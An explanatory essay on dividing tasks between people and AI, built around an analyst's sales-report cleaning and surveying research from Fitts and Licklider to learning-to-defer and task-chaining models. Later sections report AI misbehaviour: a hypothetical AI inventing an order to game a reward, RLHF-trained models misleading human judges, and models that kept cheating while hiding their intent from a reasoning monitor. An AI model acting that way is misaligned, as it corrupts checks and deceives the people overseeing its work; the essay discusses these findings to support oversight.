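# Dividing tasks between people and AI: why and how an AI should do its part in the form people expect

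## What does it mean to divide a task between a person and an AI?

When a person and an AI divide a task, the AI does some parts and the person does the rest. The work is cognitive, such as finding files, sorting records, comparing figures or writing. Engineering psychologists have studied how to split such work between people and machines since about 1950, first for air traffic control and later for aircraft, undersea vehicles and office computers. The machine's output must be correct. It must also be in a form that the person can check and continue working from, which is easy to overlook.

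### A monthly sales report

An analyst produces a sales report every month. She gathers files from the regional offices, cleans them into a single table, analyses the table and drafts slides for a meeting. Cleaning is the tedious part because two offices write dates in different formats, some orders appear twice, and one customer's name is spelled three ways. She gives the cleaning to an AI and does the rest herself.

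Suppose the table has 4,000 rows and the AI could return either of two results. In the first, the analyst gets her own spreadsheet back, with the same columns in the same order, the sixty changed cells in yellow, and a short list of the duplicate rows that the AI removed. In the second, she gets a new file with different column names in a different order, produced by a script that the AI wrote and she cannot read. Every order, date and amount is the same in both files, so they are equally accurate. But the new file is worse for the analyst, because her charts draw on column F of the old sheet and column F now holds postcodes.

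The cleaning step is a *task fragment*, a part of a larger task that one party does while others do the rest, with its own input (the raw table) and output (the clean table). A *handoff* is the point at which one party's output becomes another party's input. This fragment has a handoff at each end, and mistakes can enter at either. If the analyst forgets to mention that a negative amount means a refund, the AI may delete the refunds as typos and return a table that looks clean but is wrong.

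The *expected form* of a fragment is the method, order, format and scope that a human partner would predict or require. Method might mean correcting customer names against the customer register instead of guessing. Order matters if the analyst wants the duplicates removed before anyone adds up a column. Format is what the partner sees, such as the columns and the yellow cells. Scope includes what the AI should leave alone, so an AI that cleans the table and then adds a sales forecast has overstepped, even if the forecast is good. The expected form depends on the partner. A colleague who programs might well prefer the script, since she can read each rule once instead of reading the sixty changes it makes, as the analyst does, and she can run the script again next month.

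Over time the analyst builds a *mental model* of the AI, a set of working beliefs about what it can do and what it will do next. She may believe that it never gets dates wrong but tends to merge customer names that should stay separate. She then skims the dates and reads the names closely, which saves her time as long as the belief is true.

That leaves *verification cost*, the time and effort a person spends finding out whether the AI's part is right. It can depend heavily on the form of the work, as some invented figures show. If the AI marks the sixty cells it changed, the analyst can check them in ten minutes, at ten seconds a cell. If it returns an unmarked file, she has to compare all 4,000 rows with the old one, which takes three hours and twenty minutes at three seconds a row. If she could have cleaned the table herself in two hours, she has lost time even though the AI's changes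 were correct. She can check a random sample of 200 rows instead, but if five of the 4,000 are wrong, the sample has only about a 23 per cent chance of including any of them.

The marked spreadsheet has a weakness too. Marks make wrong changes easy to catch, but they do very little to reveal omissions. Yellow cells show only what the AI changed, so a duplicate it overlooked stays white.

### Two senses of "expect"

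To "expect" something can mean to predict it or to require it. A teacher can expect that a pupil will hand in his essay late and still expect him to hand it in on time. When a person shares work with an AI, the person's predictions come from their mental model of the AI, while the requirements come from conventions. Some conventions are written down, such as the finance department's template, but many are not, such as the rule against renaming a column that other people's charts rely on.

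Forecast and demand usually agree, which is why one word serves for both, but they can differ. After three months the analyst may know that the AI sorts the columns alphabetically, and allow five minutes to put them back. The AI is predictable, but it breaks the convention every time. The reverse can happen if company rules put refunds in a separate column and the analyst, new to the job, has never seen those rules. An AI that follows them gives her a table that meets the convention but confuses her, and she spends a quarter of an hour working out why the sales total went up.

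An AI that behaves the same way every month becomes easier to predict, but it may still not follow the template. If it does follow the template, a partner who doesn't know the template will also need a line of explanation. Copying what most people in the office do doesn't guarantee that the AI follows the rules, because common practice may differ from them.

### The older question of who does what

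Research on dividing work between people and machines began with the question of what each could do. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), which Fitts edited, he and nine other psychologists asked what role people should have in future air traffic control. They set out four possibilities: fully automatic control; automatic control with people monitoring; control mostly by machinery, with people routinely performing certain critical functions; and control primarily by people, with better equipment to analyse and display data. To help choose among these, they compared people with the machines of the day.

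| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
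| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Most of the work of cleaning a sales table belongs in the right-hand column, but deciding whether two nearly identical rows are one order or two takes judgement. Fitts's group qualified the comparison by noting that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build.

Later engineers nicknamed the list MABA–MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Taken literally, it is a rule to automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) argue that the group intended general statements about future systems, not a rule. They defend the list as a good approximation against critics such as Dekker and Woods, who would drop the question of who does what altogether.

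Some less famous passages of the 1951 report are closer to the analyst's situation. When the group visited air-route control centres, it found wide dissatisfaction with a new kind of flight progress board, the display on which controllers kept track of aircraft. In most centres the boards stood where the assistant could not see what the controller was doing, so he could not help with much of the work and learned little of the controller's job by watching. The controller's decisions were sound, but he made them in a form his assistant could not follow. Fitts and his co-authors also thought that people are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and that someone who takes over in an emergency needs to understand the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. An analyst who receives a finished file with no record of how it was produced lacks that kind of understanding.

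Nine years later the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider moved the question from control rooms to desk work. His *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) described a partnership in which a person and a computer would think through a problem together, even before anyone had formulated it properly. Part of his case came from a record he tried to keep, in the spring and summer of 1957, of what he did during the hours he counted as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant searching, calculating, plotting, and instructing an assistant how to plot. At one point he needed to compare six experimental measurements of how well people understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so it took several hours to make the data comparable and then a few seconds to read off the answer.

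This is almost exactly the sales analyst's problem. The measurement is weak, because Licklider was both the only subject and the observer. He admitted that the sampling was inadequate, and he noticed early on that the main thing he did was keep records. The 85 per cent also overstates what a machine could have saved him. He could trust the curves at a glance because he had done the conversions himself. If a machine had done them, he would have had to check them or accept them unchecked. And since the six experimenters used different measures, whoever converted the data had to choose a common one, which is more than a clerical decision.

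In Licklider's division of labour, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, define the criteria, evaluate the results, and handle the rare cases for which the computer had no routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into testable models, transform data, plot graphs, and do the "routinizable, clerical operations that fill the intervals between decisions". He did not think the two roles would always be easy to separate. For example, a person and a computer might both come up with relevant precedents, and the computer might then propose what the person already had in mind.

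He also recognized the harm a bad handoff can do. He imagined a commander directing a battle with a computer of the time. The commander formulates the problem today and sits with a programmer tomorrow. The following week the machine takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then prints a sheet of paper twenty feet long, full of numbers from which the commander can get only a tactic worth exploring. Although the calculation is quick, the commander loses the battle because of the waiting and because nobody can use the result directly.

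### Scales of automation

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a long tradition of treating automation as a yes-or-no matter, in which a task went either to the person or to the machine. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank proposed what became known as levels of automation to counter this notion. They did so in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their scale has ten levels. At the lowest, the person does the job. In the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. Two levels higher, the computer does the job and must inform the person afterwards. At the top, it decides for itself both whether to act and whether to inform anyone.

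Undersea work gave engineers good reason to want the middle of such a scale. Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes SUPERMAN, a computer-controlled manipulator. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and supervised the machine as it did the well-defined subtasks. To take a nut off a bolt, for example, the operator placed the arm on the nut and started a stored routine. The routine turned the nut, pulled on it and measured the resistance, repeating these steps until weak resistance showed that the nut was free. Control then went back to the operator. The subtask had a clear input, a clear output and an explicit test for when to hand back control. The engineers called this trading control, and distinguished it from sharing control, where the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time.

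A single scale gives the whole job one level of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits it into four stages of information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can set a different level for each stage. In the sales report, gathering files is acquisition, cleaning and analysing the table are both analysis, choosing what to put before the meeting is a decision, and drafting the slides carries it out. The cleaning step itself has all four stages, because the AI has to read the rows, detect likely duplicates, decide which copy to keep and delete the other. The analyst could let it detect duplicates freely but require her approval before it deletes any. Parasuraman and colleagues also held that automation changes what people do as well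 as replacing some of it. For example, the analyst who no longer cleans tables now reads yellow cells, which takes a different skill.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the scales' levels "more seriously than were expected". The scales were never meant to guide designers. In a 2020 article for STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a one-dimensional scale covers only cases in which more automation means less human control, and he wants designs with plenty of both. People now grade AI agents on similar scales.

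The scales grade who decides and who acts, but they also leave out how easily a person can check the AI's work, which matters when the work is shared. The AI that returned the marked spreadsheet and the AI that returned a new file made by an unreadable script can rate the same at every stage, since each did the whole cleaning job and then reported back. Yet it takes the analyst ten minutes to check the spreadsheet and an afternoon to check the other file.

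### Tool, shared product, full autonomy

The simplest way to divide the work is to use the AI as a tool for one step. The analyst sends off the raw table, gets the clean one back and does everything else herself. The AI may decide how to do the step and perform hundreds of operations without asking her. She cares about the form of the output and having enough of a record to check it.

In alternating work on a shared product, the analyst and the AI pass the spreadsheet and the slides back and forth. The AI cleans the table, the analyst notices a dip in the northern region and adds a comment, the AI breaks the northern figures down by product, she rewrites a heading, and the AI brings the other slides into line with it. Handoffs are now frequent, and each time the work has to be ready for the other to continue. A renamed column causes trouble at every turn instead of just once. The analyst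 also relies more on her mental model of the AI, because she plans each change around what she thinks the AI will do with it.

Under *full autonomy*, the AI does the whole task, from goal to result, and no person does or approves any part along the way. The analyst, or her manager, asks for the September report and receives slides. If she has to approve the clean table before the analysis begins, the arrangement is no longer fully autonomous, even if she does nothing else. The form of the intermediate work matters little as long as all goes well, but it matters again when a figure on slide nine looks odd and somebody has to trace it to a row in a regional office's file. Licklider expected machines to eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking and regarded the partnership as temporary, though it might last ten years or five hundred.

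Whether an AI does a task alone or shares it with a person depends on how broadly the task is defined. An AI that writes an entire sales report by itself is fully autonomous if the task is the report. But the sales director will use the report to set next year's targets, so for her it is part of a larger job, and she still has to check it and build on it.

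## Why should the AI's part take a form its partner expects?

A person who shares a job with an AI has to plan around the AI's part, check it and continue from it. The sales analyst can draft her slides while the AI is still cleaning the table only if she knows which columns the table will have. When the table arrives, she needs to see what changed to decide whether to rely on it. Then she has to build charts from it. If she can't predict the AI's part, she has to wait for it. If she can't check it, she has to redo it or take it on trust. If she can't continue from it, she can't finish the report, even if the table is correct.

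This doesn't mean the AI must work as she would. Few people who own a pocket calculator could describe how it multiplies, and they don't mind, because the answer comes in the expected form and is hardly ever wrong. The method matters when some answers are wrong and the person can't tell which ones by looking. This can happen when the AI cleans a sales table, because the table looks just as tidy if the AI has misjudged the near-identical rows.

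### What partners owe each other

This argument draws on research into how people work together. The psychologist Herbert Clark analysed conversation as something that two people can only do jointly, and other researchers later applied his analysis to machines. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) defines joint activity as an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with each other. A longer companion chapter, *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), gives two criteria: the parties intend to work together, and what each does depends on what the other does. By these criteria, two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms are not engaged in joint activity, and neither are two researchers who each write half a paper and join the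 halves at the end.

*Ten Challenges* sets four requirements for joint activity. The parties must agree to work together, usually without saying so, in a "Basic Compact". They must be predictable to each other and able to redirect each other. They must also maintain common ground, which is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

Klein and colleagues illustrate the compact with two drivers. Bob wants to follow Alice from a party because she knows the way to his part of town, so she has to drive more slowly, avoid weaving around traffic, and give up a shorter route that is too complicated to follow. If Bob sees her turning down one side street after another, he may conclude that she is lost and leave the convoy. Her short cut would be correct and quick, but a bad way to lead Bob. An AI that could clean the table faster by restructuring it is in Alice's position.

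The case for an expected form rests on what the person has to do next, so it holds even though an AI may not intend anything. It also holds despite the doubts Klein and colleagues raise about machines as partners. They cite Clancey's view that machines can be assistants but not collaborators, because they have no projects of their own, and they themselves thought that no automation of the time could fully enter into a Basic Compact.

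Common ground also wears away as the work goes on, because each party sees different information and interprets it differently. Klein and colleagues repeatedly found one kind of breakdown in the incidents they examined. One party believes the other knows something. The other doesn't know it, and doesn't know that he should, so he never asks, and the first party takes his silence as confirmation. The analyst's unmentioned refund rule fits this pattern, since she moves on to her slides because the AI asks nothing.

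A simulator study by Sarter and Woods, described by Klein and colleagues, suggests how hard such a gap is to repair. A pilot programmed the automation to land on runway 24 Left and to respect certain altitude limits during the descent. Air traffic control then moved the landing to 24 Right. The limits still applied, and a human co-pilot would have kept to them, but the automation deleted them when the pilot entered the new runway. The only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. Of the 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened, 12 did but could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits, and two caught the problem in time.

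The study was small, and an analyst working on a spreadsheet has more time than pilots during a descent. Still, the automation worked as designed. It failed as a partner because it dropped an instruction that any colleague would have kept, and the pilots had to notice that the instruction was missing. An AI makes the same mistake if the analyst asks it to rerun the cleaning with a corrected exchange rate and it silently drops the refund rule she gave it that morning.

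### Observability, predictability and directability

Advice to be a good partner is too general to help an engineer much. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, narrowed it to two traits that designers should build in from the beginning. Observability lets people see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, and directability lets them easily redirect it when they see a need. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work with people, add predictability as a third requirement and hold that people and robots must each meet all three for the other.

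They define observability as making visible to others the relevant parts of one's status and of one's knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings. In the sales report, the AI does this through the yellow cells, the list of deleted duplicates and a note that twelve customer names matched nothing in the register. Observability also applies to the analyst's work, so the AI should notice that the analyst has already corrected some rows by hand and leave them alone.

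Predictability means others can reasonably rely on one's actions when they plan their own. The analyst can build her charts early because column F has held the amounts every month. Johnson and colleagues use the word to cover both matching what a partner expects and letting a partner infer a goal from an action. Roboticists treat these as two properties with separate formulas.

Directability is the ability to direct others and to take direction. Suppose the analyst tells the AI that the two Hansen accounts belong to different customers. A directable AI splits those rows and leaves the rest as they were. If it cleans the whole table again and guesses differently about forty other names, it has obeyed her, but she has to recheck everything. *Ten Challenges* also recommends standing policies, which are limits that people set and can change without altering the system's code. In the companion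 chapter, something outside the AI enforces these policies. For example, a lock on the amounts column holds even if the AI misreads an instruction.

An AI can have two of these qualities and still be a poor partner. If it marks every change and works the same way each month but can't take a correction, it will merge the Hansen accounts every month, and the analyst will have to separate them by hand each time.

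Some of the most useful things a partner does are optional. Johnson and colleagues call these soft dependencies, and give as examples remarks such as "I'm running late" and "It has started to rain". They suspect, from their own observations, that good teams differ from great ones mainly in how well they handle soft dependencies. For the sales report, the AI might mention that the northern office's file has last month's date. This remark stays within the scope of the cleaning step because the analyst decides what to do about it, whereas fetching a different file without being asked would overstep it.

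An AI should report only as much as the work requires. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to aim for enough observability, predictability and directability to support the work, and warn that too much information can be as bad as too little. A log with one line for each of 4,000 rows would be complete, but the analyst would never read it. Coordination also takes time and effort, which Klein and colleagues divide into waiting for a partner to finish, managing the handoff, changing course, and working out who caused a problem. They point out that four runners make sense in a 400-metre relay, but 24 would lose more time passing the baton than they gained from fresh legs. An AI that stops to explain each of sixty small corrections wastes time in the same way.

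It is harder to reconcile fitting a partner with being predictable. An AI that learns the analyst's habits should come closer to the form she wants, but *Ten Challenges* points out that more adaptable agents may be less predictable, and that operators may hesitate to adapt to a system that keeps adapting to them. If she sorted last month's table by region and the AI therefore sorts this month's the same way, it may save her a minute or break a formula that depends on the old order. The obvious compromise is for the AI to propose a change of form before making it.

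### Steps a person can follow

In AI safety, the same reasoning applies to errors with far higher stakes, including a system learning to satisfy its measure of success in ways nobody wanted. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) sets out this reasoning. It was written by Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. An outcome-based system learns from how well its final results score, while a process-based system works in steps that people understand and supervise. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a process-based system would clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that weren't, and summarise the rest.

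Ought gives two reasons for preferring process to outcomes. First, some tasks have no outcomes to learn from, or none for decades, as with long-range forecasts and much of public policy. Engineers expected a space telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Second, where outcomes are available, corrupting the measurement may be easier for a capable system than doing the work. Suppose a company rewards its AI whenever the cleaned sales table agrees with the finance department's total. The AI could earn the reward by adding one fake order for the difference. The totals would match, but someone who checked the steps would see a new row appear during a step that should only remove rows.

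A person catches the invented row because she knows what to expect from that step. If the AI usually deletes about forty duplicates and this month it deletes four hundred, she can stop it before the error reaches a slide. With an unfamiliar method, she has no usual number to compare against, so she may not notice an error until the final figures look odd, or she may never notice it.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence from school mathematics. It compared language models trained with feedback on their final answers with models trained with feedback on each step. The two kinds made similar numbers of errors in their final answers, but getting sound reasoning as well required feedback on the steps or a learned imitation of it. The best methods cut the share of correct answers that rested on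 faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0 per cent to 3.4 per cent. Feedback on steps may therefore add little when only the answer matters, but it is more useful when a partner will continue from the reasoning.

Ought concedes that developers could almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system end to end, and that the components then stop having meanings of their own. Research on vision and language began with structured systems, and end-to-end training replaced them. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that a process-based system might protect itself by having one component reject any change that blurred the components' roles. A reader replying to the post asked why the people running such a system would add that safeguard when they were under pressure to improve results. This objection seems only partly right to me, because a company whose staff have to check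 and continue the work has its own reason to keep the steps separate.

A longer chain of steps is also harder to predict, because a person can understand every step and still not foresee what the steps do together. This often happens to people who inherit a large spreadsheet.

In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture goes further and proposes systems that reason like humans as well as showing readable steps. Such a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It would copy the logic of human thought but not the brain's neurons, and could be built with neural networks or ordinary programs. Conjecture calls any computation that nobody understands "Magic". Developers would use as little of it as possible and record where it is, much as programmers using the language Rust must label code that lacks its usual safety guarantees. The aim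 is a system whose capabilities people can predict and limit, and which fails in the ways humans do. An undated page on Conjecture's website describes a more practical version, in which developers assemble a system from components, train language models for specific tasks and use them sparingly.

The joint activity research gives this idea some support. People often work out what a teammate is thinking by asking what they themselves would think, and *Ten Challenges* observes that this usually fails with machines. If an AI reasoned as people do, it would work with the AI too. The analyst could guess which customer names the AI would confuse, because she would confuse them too.

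Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to *Cognitive Emulation*. Conjecture had deliberately withheld most technical details, and one commenter thought the rest was a wish rather than a research agenda. Others doubted that such systems could compete, since researchers had tried to build AI from understandable parts before deep learning and got much worse results. Conjecture admits that its path is slower. Another commenter argued that people are hard to interpret too, and that a system built from components can't be assumed to be interpretable until someone demonstrates it for that particular design. Someone replied that developers could read and edit an emulation's connections and rerun it thousands of times, which nobody can do with a colleague. Human-like reasoning also helps only a partner who knows the subject. As one commenter noted, someone who could look into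 Einstein's mind but knew no classical mechanics would understand nothing.

Conjecture's proposal goes further than the argument requires for dividing up a sales report. The analyst has to be able to follow the steps the AI gives her, and those steps have to be the ones that produced the table. Whether the AI thinks like a person between those steps makes little difference to her.

### When familiar-looking work is wrong

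People treat form as a sign of quality. A table in the right template, with tidy notes, looks like careful work, so a busy analyst may check it less. But an AI that invents missing figures can also put them in the right columns. A familiar form does harm if it makes people less watchful without making the work more accurate.

Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Before and after this training, the researchers gave models programming problems and questions about long reading passages. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge the output, then compared the judgements with the known answers. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong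 answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems.

On the reading questions, the trained models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers, so the form of a good answer did mislead people. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators tended to write, and a more legible form might have helped there. The time limit probably raised the error rates, but analysts at work can also be short of time.

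Training can also aim to make written solutions legible, meaning easy for a reader to check. Kirchner, Chen, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tried this on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. In each round of training, a small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. Larger models, the provers, then train in one of two roles. A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky prover earns one for wrong solutions that it accepts. The next round's verifier learns from these new solutions, including the sneaky prover's.

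Over the rounds, people with little time became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had taken part in the training. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for correct answers alone, its solutions became harder for people to check, but its accuracy improved more than the legible model's. People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the game that produces clear correct work also produces wrong work that looks clear. The method also needs problems with known answers, and the question of whether two rows are the same order may not have one.

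DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the trade-off between readability and performance in a widely used model. An early version learned to reason mainly from rewards for correct final answers, and its written working was hard to read and mixed languages. When the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, the working became more readable but performance fell slightly.

Written working has also helped catch misconduct, though training can make it less reliable. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, had a weaker model read a stronger model's reasoning on programming tasks. This exposed cheating far better than checking the stronger model's actions and output alone. They then penalised the stronger model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training,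 it still cheated but stopped writing down its intention. The written steps were good evidence only while the model wasn't rewarded for making them look innocent. A company that trains its AI to produce change notes the analyst likes should not treat those notes as proof that the changes are right.

### What form can guarantee

A good form can guarantee that certain tests are quick. If the raw table had 4,040 rows and the AI lists 40 duplicates that it removed, the clean table must have 4,000 rows. If the raw amounts came to £812,400, the deleted rows came to £9,150 and the AI changed no amounts, the new total must be £803,250. The analyst can work out both figures herself in a minute or two from the raw file and the list of deletions. If the AI had added an invented order, its table would fail the test, however tidy its notes were.

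She can't tell from the totals whether the 40 rows were duplicates. Because the AI listed them, she can look each one up and ring the regional office about the doubtful ones. The list, like the yellow cells, leaves out whatever the AI overlooked. She can sort the raw file by order number and look for missed duplicates, or she can plant ten duplicates before she hands the file over and count how many the AI finds. If it finds all ten, and they were as hard to spot as the real ones, it has probably missed few of the real ones.

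## Which parts of a task should the AI take?

The simplest rule is to give each step to whoever does it better. The sales analyst would hand over the cleaning, which takes her two hours, but choose what to show the meeting herself, because she knows which figures the sales director worries about. When she compares her time with the AI's, she has to add the time she spends checking its work to the AI's total.

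Even if we count the checking, the rule assumes that the other steps stay the same whoever does this one. Dekker and Woods (2002) challenged that assumption in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, their critique of lists such as Fitts's. They argued that replacing a person with a machine at one step creates new work, because somebody has to instruct the machine and notice when it goes wrong, and that it also changes what people know when they reach the next step. Designers often overlook these effects and expect to get the same job done faster.

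When the analyst cleaned the table herself, she noticed things like one office entering most of its orders on the last day of the month, so she knew why a chart showed a dip in the third week. Now the AI cleans the table, and she first sees the dip on a slide and spends 25 minutes tracing it. After ten minutes of checking, she seems to have saved 110 minutes, but the tracing reduces that to 85. She should still hand over the cleaning, but she would have lost time by handing over a twenty-minute step that led to the same tracing.

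Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask instead how people and machines can get along. But the analyst still has to decide what to give the AI this month. She can allow for their objection by comparing how the whole job goes with the AI doing a step and without it. Computer scientists have worked out a version of this comparison for the many small decisions inside one step, and economists have done so for the steps of a longer job.

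### Passing single cases to a person

Suppose the analyst's table has 100 pairs of rows that might be duplicates. She can give some pairs to an AI and the rest to a person. In *learning to defer*, developers train an AI to decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a person. Madras and colleagues introduced the problem, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). Mozannar and Sontag then showed how to train the part that decides cases together with the part that chooses which ones to pass on, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020).

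One half is a classifier, $h$, which gives an answer. The other is a rejector, $r$, which decides who answers. For a case $x$ with the correct answer $y$, $r(x)=0$ leaves the case with the classifier and $r(x)=1$ passes it to the person, whose answer is $m$. Training tries to minimise a joint loss:

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,(1-r(x))\cdot l(x,y,h(x))+r(x)\cdot l_{\exp}(x,y,m)\right]$$

Here $l$ is the loss from the classifier's answer and $l_{\exp}$ is the loss from using the person. Since $r(x)$ is always zero or one, each case adds only the loss from whichever of the two answered it, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over all cases. If the rejector passes the person a case that the classifier would have got wrong, the classifier's mistake adds no loss.

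If the only goal is to avoid mistakes, the best rejector passes a case to the person when she is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. A designer can also count her time as a reason not to pass a case on, and then fewer cases reach her. The system learns from a sample of her past decisions and doesn't need a record of how she made them. Without that record, some cases are hard to sort, because she may rely on information the AI doesn't have, such as a phone call from a regional office.

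The best AI for such a team can perform worse on its own than another AI. In the invented figures below, 60 of the 100 pairs come from wholesale customers and 40 from the web shop. The analyst knows the wholesale customers well and never misjudges their pairs. In each team, she takes the wholesale pairs and the AI takes the web pairs.

| | Wholesale pairs right (of 60) | Web pairs right (of 40) | Total alone | Total in a team with the analyst |
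|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 60 | 28 | 88 | |
| First AI | 51 | 34 | 85 | 94 |
| Second AI | 36 | 38 | 74 | 98 |

The second AI is the better one for her to work with, because it does well on the pairs she tends to get wrong. A buyer who tested the two AIs separately would choose the first, which gets eleven more pairs right. The second AI's poor record on wholesale customers does no harm as long as the rejector can tell the two kinds of pair apart.

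Mozannar and Sontag's analysis implies that the best classifier for the team differs from the best classifier on its own only when the AI has limited data or a limited capacity to learn. When a model can't be good at everything, training it on cases the person already gets right wastes some of its capacity. In 200 trials on artificial data, they trained a simple classifier to ignore the cases an artificial expert got right. On average, the resulting team was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than a team that trained its classifier on all the cases and used a separate model to estimate when the expert would be right.

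They also tried the method on small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and horses, using labels from crowdworkers to simulate an average human annotator. The annotator alone was right 95.2 per cent of the time. The jointly trained system classified about half the photographs itself, got 99.2 per cent of those right, and raised the team's accuracy to 96.3 per cent. The system with separately trained parts classified nearly 80 per cent of the photographs itself, and the team's accuracy was 95.1 per cent, no better than the annotator's alone.

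The annotator's share of the work also became harder. These figures imply that the annotator was right on about 93 per cent of the photographs that the better system passed on. A real analyst who sees only the pairs that are too hard for the AI may get tired and lose practice, which a simulated annotator doesn't. The loss function treats the annotator's accuracy on each case as given, so it doesn't account for the kind of change that Dekker and Woods warned about.

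A team can have worse faults than either member. Mozannar and Sontag also ran an experiment on detecting hateful and offensive tweets. The classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, by 23 percentage points. The gap was 3 points for a simulated expert. When a system gave each tweet to whichever it estimated to be more reliable, the gap grew to 45 points, which testing the classifier and the expert separately would not have revealed. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better.

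Later researchers extended the method to choose among several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* also points out that the early training methods, including the 2020 one, may fail to find a classifier and a rejector that would make no mistakes together, even if the available models include such a pair.

### Chains of steps

Learning to defer assigns each case to a person or the AI, and treats the cases as separate. In a sales report, each step's output is the next step's input, so what the AI does just before and after a step also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this dependence between steps.

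They describe a job as a sequence of necessary steps $s_1,\dots,s_m$. A worker can do step $i$ by hand in time $t_i^M$ or have the AI do it. Each AI attempt takes the worker time $t_i^A$ to write the request and check the result. It succeeds with probability $q_i=\alpha^{d_i}$, where $\alpha$ is the general quality of the AI and $d_i$ is how difficult the step is for an AI. The worker repeats the attempt until it succeeds, so the expected time is $t_i^A/q_i$.

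Neighbouring AI steps can form a *chain*. The AI then feeds the output of one step straight into the next, and the worker checks only the output of the last. A chain that runs from step $\ell$ to step $r$ takes an expected

$$\frac{t_r^A}{\prod_{i=\ell}^{r} q_i}$$

The fraction's numerator is the worker's time on the last step alone, and its denominator is the probability that every step in the chain succeeds. Adding a step therefore adds no checking, but it makes failure more likely, and after a failure the AI has to run the whole chain again.

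This means the simplest rule, giving each step to whoever is better at it, doesn't always save time. If the worker does a step by hand in the middle of a chain of AI steps, she has to check the AI's work before that step as well as after it. So it can be quicker to let the AI do the step, even if she is better at it.

Demirer and colleagues give an example that can be expressed in minutes. A job has ten steps, and each takes five minutes by hand or one minute per attempt with an AI. The AI always succeeds at five of the steps and succeeds one time in ten at each of the other five. If easy and hard steps alternate, the worker should have the AI do the easy ones, check each result, and do the hard ones herself. The job then takes 30 minutes. If the five easy steps come first, one check covers all of them and the job takes 26 minutes, although the AI is no better at any step. Demirer and colleagues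 suggest a similar contrast in teaching. A lecturer does research, slides and examples in one block of preparation, which an AI could take over as one chain of steps, whereas a tutor does them between exchanges with a student.

With many steps, a person can't compare every arrangement, because the number of them grows exponentially. A short calculation finds the quickest one anyway. Let $C[k]$ be the least time in which the first $k$ steps can be finished, with $C[0]=0$. Then

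$$C[k]=\min\left\{C[k-1]+t_k^M,\ \ \min_{\ell<k}\left(C[\ell]+\frac{t_k^A}{\prod_{i=\ell+1}^{k}q_i}\right)\right\}$$

Either the worker does step $k$ by hand or an AI chain ends there. In the second case, the calculation checks every possible starting step for that chain. For $m$ steps, this takes on the order of $m^2$ operations.

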